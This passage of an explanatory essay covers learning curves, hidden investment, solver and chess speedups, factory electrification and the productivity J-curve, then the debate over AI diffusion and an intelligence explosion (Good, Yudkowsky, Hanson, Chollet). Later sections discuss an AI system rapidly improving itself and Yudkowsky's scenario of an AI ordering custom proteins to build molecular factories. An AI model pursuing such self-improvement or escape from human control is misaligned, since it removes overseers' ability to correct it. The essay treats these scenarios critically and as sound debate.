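Here $x$ is cumulative output, $a$ is the cost of the first unit, and $b$ measures how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by $2^{-b}$. If cost falls 20 percent per doubling, then $2^{-b} = 0.8$, so $b = -\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$. At that rate, if the first unit takes 100 hours of work, the second takes 80, the fourth 64, the eighth about 51 and the thousandth about 11.

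On this curve, each doubling of cumulative output brings the same percentage gain, but at a steady rate of production each doubling takes longer than the last. A factory that makes 1,000 units a year doubles its cumulative output during its second year. The next doubling takes two more years, and the one after that takes four. Improvement therefore slows over time unless production keeps expanding, and it can slow quickly. At one car plant, Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson found that defects per car fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks of production. After that, according to Chicago Booth, they fell by only another 10 percent.

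This makes Horndal harder to explain by repetition alone. Suppose a steelworks has run at a constant rate for 50 years and continues at that rate for another 15. Its cumulative output rises by only 30 percent. On a 20 percent learning curve, the labour needed per ton would fall by about 8 percent. At Horndal, output per worker rose by 35 percent, which means the labour needed per ton fell by about 26 percent. The 50 years are invented, but the same problem would arise for any long-established plant. People at Horndal must have been doing more than repeating the same work.

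Hendel and Spiegel tested whether repetition drove the improvement at the steel mill they studied. If it did, output should have depended on how much steel the mill had already made, even after accounting for the passage of time. They found no sign of this and concluded that learning comes from active experiments and does not happen automatically. The test is weak, though, because cumulative output and time rise together almost perfectly in a mill that never stops, which makes their effects difficult to separate statistically.

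Cause and effect in the learning curve may also run partly in reverse, because falling costs let a firm lower its prices and sell more, which raises its cumulative output. Wartime production partly avoids this problem because governments order weapons and ships whether or not they have become cheaper.

### Liberty ships and hidden investment

The most famous wartime example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that American yards built by the thousand during the Second World War. The labour needed for each ship fell rapidly while the design hardly changed, so economists treated the yards as an almost pure case of learning by doing.

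Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records in the US National Archives to reconstruct how much the yards had invested in equipment. When he included this investment, the estimated rate of learning changed considerably. As Hendel and Spiegel put it, a large part of the gain that others had attributed to learning came from massive investment that nobody had measured. Thompson also found that part of the increase came at the expense of quality, as ships built in faster and more productive periods were more likely to fracture.

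Hidden investment can greatly distort an estimate of the gain from better use. By a common rule of thumb in economics, output per worker rises with the cube root of equipment per worker. Suppose a yard doubles both its output and its equipment per worker. The equipment alone would have multiplied output per worker by $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26, which leaves a factor of about 1.59 for everything else. Someone who thought the equipment hadn't changed would report a 100 percent gain from better use, when the true figure was about 59 percent. If some of the ships were also worse, even 59 percent would be too high.

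The same doubt applies to Horndal because its owners replaced broken equipment, and a replacement may be better than the original. The steel mill is a stronger case because Hendel and Spiegel knew the total invested and the dates of several upgrades, and because billets are a standard product.

Thompson's later work offers some evidence that such gains last. Earlier researchers had estimated that shipyards quickly lost much of what they had learned, for example when experienced workers left. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data and found a much lower rate of forgetting, possibly zero. An organisation that forgets little can keep its higher level of productivity even after it stops improving.

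### New solvers on old computers

Computing allows a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can run new software on an old computer. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies every condition in a logical formula. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check chip designs and software for errors.

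Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. They concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware. The old computers were at some disadvantage, since programmers write modern solvers for machines with far more memory.

Part of the explanation is that each additional true-or-false variable doubles the number of combinations, so a program that tries them all can handle only about ten more variables on a computer 1,000 times as fast. Modern solvers avoid most of the search. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. One such condition can eliminate an enormous number of possibilities.

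Related gains occurred in *linear programming*, which finds the best plan when costs and resource use are proportional to the quantities chosen, as when a refinery decides how much of each fuel to make. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report to the US president by his science advisers, cites an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and software of 1988 took about a minute by 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold speedup, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

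The gain on a single problem can be much larger than the typical gain. In *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Thorsten Koch, Timo Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured average gains across many problems, including some in *mixed-integer programming*, where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send.

| Average speed-up, about 2001 to 2020 | From hardware | From algorithms | Total |
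|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

Hardware contributed more than algorithms in linear programming, while the reverse was true in mixed-integer programming. Koch and colleagues stress that the figures vary widely between problems. They also stress that the figures understate progress in algorithms, because the old software could not solve many of today's problems in any reasonable time, which leaves no old solving time to compare with the new one.

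The gains seem to have slowed. Grötschel put the improvement in mixed-integer algorithms between 1991 and 2008 at a factor of about 30,000, or roughly 80 percent a year. Koch and colleagues' factor of 50 over two decades is about 22 percent a year. The two estimates cover different problems and overlapping years, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the gap between them is too large to dismiss. Some of the earlier gains came from old ideas. In 1958 Ralph Gomory published a method for adding constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones, but most programmers considered it impractical until the 1990s. A stock of unused ideas can produce very fast progress until it runs out. Even the slower rate is much higher than any at Horndal or the steel mill.

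The gains from better hardware and better algorithms multiply in these figures almost by definition. A program's running time is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the computer performs per second, so if better software halves the operations and better hardware doubles the speed, the program finishes in a quarter of the time. The gains don't simply multiply when an algorithm suits one kind of machine better than another, as happens in chess.

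### Chess and the computers behind the software

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with custom chess chips, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Michael Hippke (2020) asked how little computing power modern software would have needed to do the same. He reduced the computation available to Stockfish 8, a strong recent chess program, and estimated that it would play at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994.

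Hippke calls this gap a hardware *overhang*, meaning that the computers of 1994 could have played much better chess than they did with the programs of 1994. He estimates the gap at about ten years of progress, or a factor of at least 100 in computation.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player who is $d$ points stronger than an opponent can expect an average score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

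where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. In a later post Hippke gave Stockfish 8 a rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 with the computation of a 1997 desktop computer. With a lead of 400 points, the program on the modern machine would therefore score about 91 percent against the same program on the old one. Even the slower version would have been well above Kasparov, whose peak rating was 2,851.

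Chess programs have continued to improve, but some newer methods depend more on new hardware. Hippke found that programs built on neural networks lose more strength on slow machines than traditional programs do. For these programs, better software adds more strength on a better computer, so no single number describes how much the software contributed.

The comparison also leaves out some equipment, much as the early studies of Liberty ships did. Stockfish's developers test a proposed change by having versions of the program play thousands of games against each other on volunteers' computers, and keep the change if the new version scores better. A programmer in 1994 could have run the finished program but would not have had the computing power for the experiments that produced it. Hippke's result shows what a 1994 computer could do with software developed on later computers. People using only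 the computers of 1994 could probably have written much less of that software. The same doubt applies to improvements around a fixed AI model, such as a new scaffold, if developers need more capable models to find them.

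## How work is rebuilt around a new technology

Better equipment often adds little to output until people reorganise their work around it. The standard example is the electrification of American factories, which took about forty years. David (1990) used this history to suggest why computers had not yet done much for productivity. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow had remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

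### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983) describes the drawbacks in *From Shafts to Wires*. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The whole network turned all day, even when only a few machines were running. A broken shaft stopped work in an entire room, and a broken engine could stop work in the entire factory.

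Manufacturers probably began to drive machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam some distance upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some owners switched to *group drive*, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft that drove one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way. Owners could stop one department while the others kept running, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so even the largest of these savings lowered total cost by less than 1 percent.

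The big gains came with *unit drive*, a separate motor on each machine. It required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work and move them whenever the work changed. Without shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building, and skylights could let in daylight. Workers could adjust a machine's speed without shifting a belt. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the old system.

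In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that many manufacturers had raised output by 20 to 30 percent, and some by more, without adding space, machines or staff. These manufacturers were early adopters describing their successes at engineering meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

Such gains took much longer to appear in national figures. The table shows the electric share of the power capacity that drove factory machinery and two measures of productivity. The 1889 share comes from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and the other figures come from Devine.

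| Year | Electric share | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 87 | 111 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

In the twenty years to 1919, electricity went from a marginal source of power to the main one, yet output per hour grew by only about 1.2 percent a year. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72 percent and output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, by 52 percent.

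David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright found that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that had electrified further.

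### Why it took so long

Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's explanation that the delay was largely due to the cost of replacing steam- and water-powered factories that still worked. Unit drive therefore spread mainly through new factories, which required architects and engineers who knew how to design them. They could gain that experience only by working out the details in many different industries and places.

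The machines also had to change, because manufacturers had always built them to run from belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range for individual motors. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

Electricity was also expensive at first. According to David, its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year for a decade, and by about 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. At those rates, the 1920 price was about a fifth of the 1902 price. Electrification is therefore an imperfect example of people learning to use a fixed technology, because the technology became much cheaper while they were learning.

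Changes in the labor market also influenced factories in the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Firms responded by hiring more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright consider this change in the labor market largely independent of electrification, and attribute the surge in productivity to the two together.

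Part of the delay is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a new method cuts the cost of a product by a fraction $k$, and that a share $s$ of production uses it. The average cost is then $1 - ks$ times the old one, and productivity grows at the rate

$$\frac{k\,s'}{1-ks}$$

where $s'$ is the speed at which the share is rising. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point and then slowly again. The numerator therefore peaks at 50 percent adoption. Because the denominator is still shrinking at that point, productivity growth peaks a little later. For a cost saving of 30 percent on a standard (logistic) S-curve, the peak comes at about 54 percent adoption.

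David notes that this result fits the timing in American factories, but he warns against reading too much into it. Weak early productivity growth is no reason to write off a technology. However, the result does not show that a surge will follow, or that a later technology will take as long as electricity did.

### Core technology and applications raise each other's value

Economists call electricity a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses across the economy and prompts further inventions. David and Wright worry that economists now apply the label too widely, from waterwheels to lasers. They quote Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who argued in 1995 that such technologies open up opportunities rather than offer complete solutions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe *innovational complementarities*, in which a better core technology makes research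 and development more productive in the industries that use it, and better applications in turn make it more rewarding to improve the core technology.

The power companies illustrate the second effect. Steam turbines could make electricity much cheaper, but only on a large scale, so the companies needed more customers. In 1905, according to Devine, Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. Factories that learned to use motors well bought more power. This demand helped justify bigger turbines, which made power cheaper for the next factory.

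A small model shows how the two effects interact. Let $z$ be the quality of the core technology and $a$ the amount of application work, and suppose that their combined value is

$$V = z\,a$$

An extra unit of application work adds $z$ to the value, and an extra unit of core quality adds $a$, so each adds more when there is more of the other. Suppose also that application work takes effort worth $a^2/2$, so that each improvement is harder than the last. People stop when the effort for one more unit would equal the value it adds, which happens at $a = z$.

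If $z = 1$, then $a = 1$ and the value is 1. If the core technology then becomes twice as good, the value immediately doubles to 2. It also becomes worthwhile to do twice as much application work, which doubles the value again, to 4. The second doubling comes from application, but the extra work would not have been worthwhile without the better core technology. The fourfold gain therefore can't be attributed to application or capability alone.

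If the core technology stays fixed at $z = 1$, application work stops at $a = 1$. In this model, applying a fixed technology brings a one-time gain, and progress continues only if application work becomes easier, for instance because people learn from one another's experience. Reaching that stopping point can still take many years. The steel mill that Hendel and Spiegel studied was still improving after twelve years with the same furnace.

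Anyone with a limited budget also has to choose between using an existing technology better and improving the technology itself. An engineer can spend next month on a better tool for an existing machine or on a better machine, and one may well add more for the money.

### Gains that statistics first hide and then exaggerate

Official statistics count a firm's purchase of a computer as an investment. When employees spend a year redesigning procedures around the computer, the statistics usually count the employees' wages as a cost but don't count the new procedures as an asset. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that this makes productivity growth look too low in a technology's early years and too high later.

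For example, suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces goods worth 10 a year. One year, ten of them redesign the firm's procedures instead. The firm produces goods worth only 900, so measured productivity falls from 10 to 9 per worker. But it has also produced new procedures, and if we value these at what they cost, total output is still 1,000. The next year, all 100 workers use the new procedures and produce goods worth 1,150. Measured productivity rises 28 percent, from 9 to 11.5, although it is only 15 percent higher than before the redesign. Even 15 percent slightly overstates the real gain, because some of the extra output is the return on the earlier investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

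Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent higher than the official figure if the statistics had included such hidden investment in computer hardware and software. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, and found stronger effects for software than for hardware. On these figures, official statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. Hidden investment in AI still had only a small effect in 2018, but the effect was growing.

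Hidden investment probably explains only part of the slow productivity growth that Solow noticed. According to David, total factor productivity grew by 0.11 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, nearly two percentage points slower than between 1950 and 1972. Even if the whole 11.3 percent gap had arisen after 1988, it would have added only about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, also found that the slowdown was stronger in the computer era than during electrification.

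The J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology's poor results. Low productivity growth may mean that firms are investing in ways the statistics don't count, or that the technology isn't very useful. To tell these apart, economists need separate evidence of how much firms are spending on reorganisation, which ordinary accounts leave out.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path. Their argument, which Narayanan presents in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides technological change into three stages. *Invention* produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT. *Innovation* turns these into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. *Diffusion* is the spread of those products, first to early adopters and then over a longer period as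 people adapt what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the whole process to take decades.

Invention slows when researchers need knowledge they can get only from real-world experience, such as the results of experiments on people. Innovation is slow because of the big gap between models and products. A model that does a task correctly nine times out of ten may score well on a test but still be useless for issuing invoices. Diffusion is limited by how fast people change their habits. In an interview with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan said that adoption also depends on how fast organisations can work out new business models, whereas capability advances by a different logic. He and Kapoor add that some outcomes are too unpredictable for more intelligence to help much.

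The stages also influence one another. When people use a product, developers learn where it fails and what customers want, which helps them improve the next one. A company that makes self-driving cars, for example, learns about rare hazards mainly by putting cars on the road, but it can't put many there until they are safe enough. Slow adoption therefore slows innovation. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described the same loop, but Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how it can hold progress back.

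If they are right, a pause in developing new models would matter less than expected, at least for some years, because products and organisations would still be catching up with existing models. For the same reason, faster progress in models would have a delayed and weaker effect on the economy.

### Is AI easier to adopt than electricity?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that it understates how much superintelligent AI could change. The disagreement is partly about how capable AI will become, but two differences between AI and electricity matter even for less capable systems.

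One difference is that AI doesn't need new factories. A company can release a product over the internet to billions of existing phones and computers in a day. In a passage that *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that adoption means using software, not just having access to it. People still need time to change how they work and to learn what can go wrong. They also argue that comparisons with the personal computer can mislead, because a computer was expensive, whereas trying an AI system costs little and many people use one for only a few hours. By some measures, they say, generative AI may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

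The distinction between access and use is sound, and it also applies to the fast-growing revenue of AI companies, since a firm can pay for a product without changing how its employees work. But the objection removes much of the reason to expect a delay as long as electricity's. David blamed that delay largely on old factories that were too good to scrap, and most AI users have nothing comparable to scrap. Also, when a developer puts a better model behind an existing product, every user gets it at once without any effort, whereas a factory owner had to buy and install each better motor.

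The other difference is that AI can do some of the reorganising. An electric motor could not design a factory, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. In the model above, a better core technology therefore also lowers the cost of application work. Suppose that doubling $z$ also halves the cost of any given amount of application work. People then do four times as much of it as before, and the value rises eightfold instead of fourfold.

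Narayanan and Kapoor's later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives a partial answer. It says their argument would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the systems and ought to stay there. For instance, a hospital may need a regulator's approval before it lets software choose treatments, and better software does not necessarily make the regulator decide faster.

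This answer is both a prediction and a recommendation. People may agree that such limits ought to stay and still remove them under pressure from competitors. New firms could also bypass reluctant organisations by building their work around AI from the start, much as unit drive spread during electrification mainly through new plants, whose owners had no old equipment to protect. These firms would still need customers who trusted them and, in some industries, a licence. AI could greatly shorten the delay from design, programming and training, but it can do much less about the time people take to trust a new system or permit its use.

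## The argument that raw intelligence decides, and the replies

An AI system that can reorganise a company's work might also be able to design better AI systems. I. J. Good built an argument on this possibility in 1965, defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

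The conclusion also needs the premise that the improvements don't shrink too fast. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Yudkowsky (2013) set out to defend this premise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

### How much further improvement does an improvement bring?

Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. If one neutron leads to an average of $k$ neutrons in the next round, it becomes $k^n$ neutrons after $n$ rounds. The reaction dies out when $k$ is 0.9, but when $k$ is 1.1, one neutron becomes about 117 after 50 rounds.

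The length of a round matters as much as $k$. In Fermi's reactor $k$ was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. With the same $k$ and no need for late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that improves its own code could finish a round quickly, but one that needs new chip factories would take years.

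Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns fall off steeply. For example, if work $w$ produces an improvement of $\ln w$, then 1,000 units of work produce an improvement of 6.908, and adding that improvement to the original work raises the result only to 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", $k$ is slightly above 1, as it seems to be in the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would eventually be doubling somewhere between monthly and yearly. In an "intelligence explosion", $k$ is well above 1 and the rounds are short.

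He expects an explosion, and his main evidence is human evolution. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees' brains, and natural selection produced the difference by blind trial and error.
2. The practical difference is enormous. People have landed on the Moon.
3. Improvements did not become drastically harder to find. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
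4. People made all their later discoveries without being able to enlarge or redesign their brains, whereas an AI system could use its discoveries to improve itself.
5. A sufficiently capable AI system would therefore improve much faster than human civilisation has.

To support the third premise, Yudkowsky points out that the brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. When a mutation let the brain do the same work with less energy, natural selection could have favoured a smaller brain. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. He admits that this shows only the direction of the effect, and that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in the recent past.

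### What the comparison with chimpanzees shows

No single human could reach the Moon without inherited knowledge, so the second premise compares a civilisation with an ape. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that makes this objection. Hanson argues that humans outcompeted other primates mainly by sharing culture. This ability plausibly has a threshold, so a modest difference between brains could have been enough to cross it. If he is right, most of the gap between humans and apes comes from what Muthukrishna and Henrich call the collective brain, and a species can cross the threshold only once.

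Henrich's equation for the growth of skill shows how such a threshold could work. Imagine three species, each with 1,000 learners and $\beta = 1$, that differ only in $\alpha$, the loss in copying:

| Loss in copying ($\alpha$) | Change in skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.52 |
| 7 | +0.48 |
| 6 | +1.48 |

The first species loses complex skills, while the second accumulates them. After enough generations, a small difference in ability to learn becomes a huge difference in technology. Moving from the second species to the third can't turn decline into growth again, but it triples the rate of growth. So even if culture explains most of the human advantage, better learners could still be very valuable.

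Yudkowsky anticipated the objection. He grants that language and large numbers may explain much of the gap, but argues that individual intelligence was also necessary. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, he thinks they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also doubts that humans have crossed the whole threshold, because they pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy a skill exactly. He acknowledges a possible answer, that going from no sharing to a little may matter more than going from a little to a lot, but he asks why printing and then the Industrial Revolution would in that case have brought larger gains than speech or writing.

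The printing press is good evidence that sharing knowledge can still bring large gains, but it gives little support to the case for better brains, because it helped people whose brains hadn't changed. AI systems also start with much of human culture, since developers train them on human writing. They can't gain it a second time, but they can pass on what they learn more easily and accurately than people do.

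The chimpanzee comparison therefore shows that a modest increase in capability can have enormous effects when it lets knowledge accumulate, but we can't infer from it what the next increase would do.

### Can one project out-innovate the world?

Hanson specifically doubts a *local* explosion, in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources overtakes everyone else within weeks. On his blog Overcoming Bias, responding to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he describes intelligence as the ability to do many mental tasks, which requires thousands of good specialised parts, or "modules". A much better innovator would need better versions of most of them. Since the rest of the world is also trying to innovate, he asks what would give one small project such a large advantage. Secrecy would stop rivals from building on its discoveries, but it would also deprive the project of revenue.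 Hanson compares people who expect a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging one by himself.

Hanson's historical example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of their exchanges from 2008 onwards, Hanson calls Engelbart the person who came closest to using tools to make better tools in a rapid loop. Engelbart set out the plan in 1962, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

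Yudkowsky answered that the difference is the speed of the self-improvement loop. The computer mouse helped Engelbart's programmers work but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI system could improve its own ability to make improvements. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI systems would build on their own successes more easily than human teams with tools.

Yudkowsky also thinks the rest of the world is a weaker competitor than it looks. Most people aren't scientists, every scientist spends years learning what others already know, and speech carries little information. He cites a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov played a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months. But Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and conceded that this substantially weakens the evidence.

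AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, is a better example. It started without any human games and surpassed centuries of human knowledge after three days of playing against itself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson called its predecessor AlphaGo an unusually large advance, but no larger than others in 70 years of computing. Go is also unusually suited to fast learning, because a computer can play millions of games under exact rules. A system that designs drugs can't learn how a drug affects patients by playing against itself.

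Later developments have weakened Hanson's argument in one respect. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away and would require many specialised parts. Developers have since trained large networks by fairly general methods, and one such model can write, program and work on mathematics. Muehlhauser also agreed with a reader's complaint that Hanson's sources support his claims less strongly than his wording suggests.

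Hanson's doubt about a single winner has held up better. In 2026, systems from Google DeepMind, xAI and Cassi AI all scored close to the best human forecasters on the same benchmark, so no developer was far ahead of the others at that task. However, Yudkowsky's scenario starts only when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so close competition before then is weak evidence against it.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

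Chollet challenged the idea on different grounds in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked.

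One of Chollet's claims is that general intelligence doesn't exist. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains patterns, so methods can be more or less general in practice. He used a rule for predicting the next toss of a possibly biased coin. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives heads a probability of

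$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

A rule that estimates the chance of heads from past flips gives about 67 percent after 150 heads and 75 tails. A method that always predicts 73 percent works best for a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, but the rule soon does almost as well on that coin and much better on most others. A person is more general still, and can also notice when heads and tails alternate. This answers the theorem, but it doesn't show how much more general than a person a machine could become.

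Chollet also argued that if intelligence determined power, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve the great unsolved problems and control the world. Yudkowsky answered that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so we can't infer the limits of intelligence from the differences among them, just as we can't infer from the cleverest chimpanzee whether a human can reach the Moon. The reply is convincing because the human range is narrow compared with what machines might achieve.

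They disagreed less about science. Chollet claimed that scientific progress has been roughly linear despite ever more researchers and better tools, because the obstacles grow too. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to slow a single AI system. He offered no measurements to show that bureaucracy was the main cause. His reply removes several reasons for ruling out an intelligence explosion but does not show that one will happen, and he said it was not meant to make the whole case.

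### Are people already near the limit?

In March 2026 Chollet proposed a more specific limit. He described intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, and compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because further work changes little near the bound. Towell explains the ratio as how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations, in a post on his personal blog titled *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet accepts that individual people are not quite at the limit and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

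Towell objects that a notebook stores information but doesn't let anyone think about all of it at once. People can consider only about seven items together, so they may miss a pattern that involves hundreds. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes from interactions among many of their parts, a problem people had failed to solve for decades. AlphaFold's success is good evidence that human thinking has important limits that tools such as notebooks don't remove. But it may not refute Chollet's claim about efficiency, because AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had worked out.

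AlphaFold also bears on Yudkowsky's scenario. In 2013 he suggested that an AI system able to predict protein structures could order custom proteins by email and soon build molecular factories. AlphaFold now predicts many structures well, but no such factories have followed. AlphaFold is a narrow system with no plans of its own, so this doesn't test the whole scenario, but there seem to be more steps between prediction and manufacture than he implied.

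Another argument for diminishing returns is that each gain in intelligence takes a multiple of the previous computation. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that the human range of IQ, about 90 points, corresponds to roughly a hundredfold difference in training computation. At 45 points for every tenfold increase, an "IQ of 3,000" would require about $10^{64}$ times the computation of an average person. IQ scores compare people with one another, so it isn't clear what a score of 3,000 would mean. The estimate also covers only how much intelligence extra computation adds, not how much an extra point of intelligence achieves.

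Both IQ and the ball treat intelligence as one quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject this approach and expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. If so, people could be near the limit at some tasks and far below it at others.

### Mathematics and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI can far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks, such as chess. In other tasks, they argue, chance creates an "irreducible error" that no forecaster can avoid, and trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

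In mathematics, human ability was clearly not close to a limit. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed. Terence Tao, whom Smith calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help understand the solution. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept such results as another exception, because chance plays no part in whether a proof is valid.

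But that exception matters a great deal for Good's argument, because his machine needs to be good at designing machines, and AI research resembles mathematics more than elections. Researchers can often run a new program and measure whether it works better, though large experiments are expensive. AI systems could therefore become much better than people at improving AI, even if elections remain hard to predict.

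Forecasting is a more direct test. Researchers often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is $q$ and a forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first part is irreducible. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and someone who says 60 percent expects 0.22, so there is little room to improve. But the true probability depends on what information people can get. With better polling, a forecaster might justifiably say 95 percent for one candidate and 10 percent for another, and get a much better average score.

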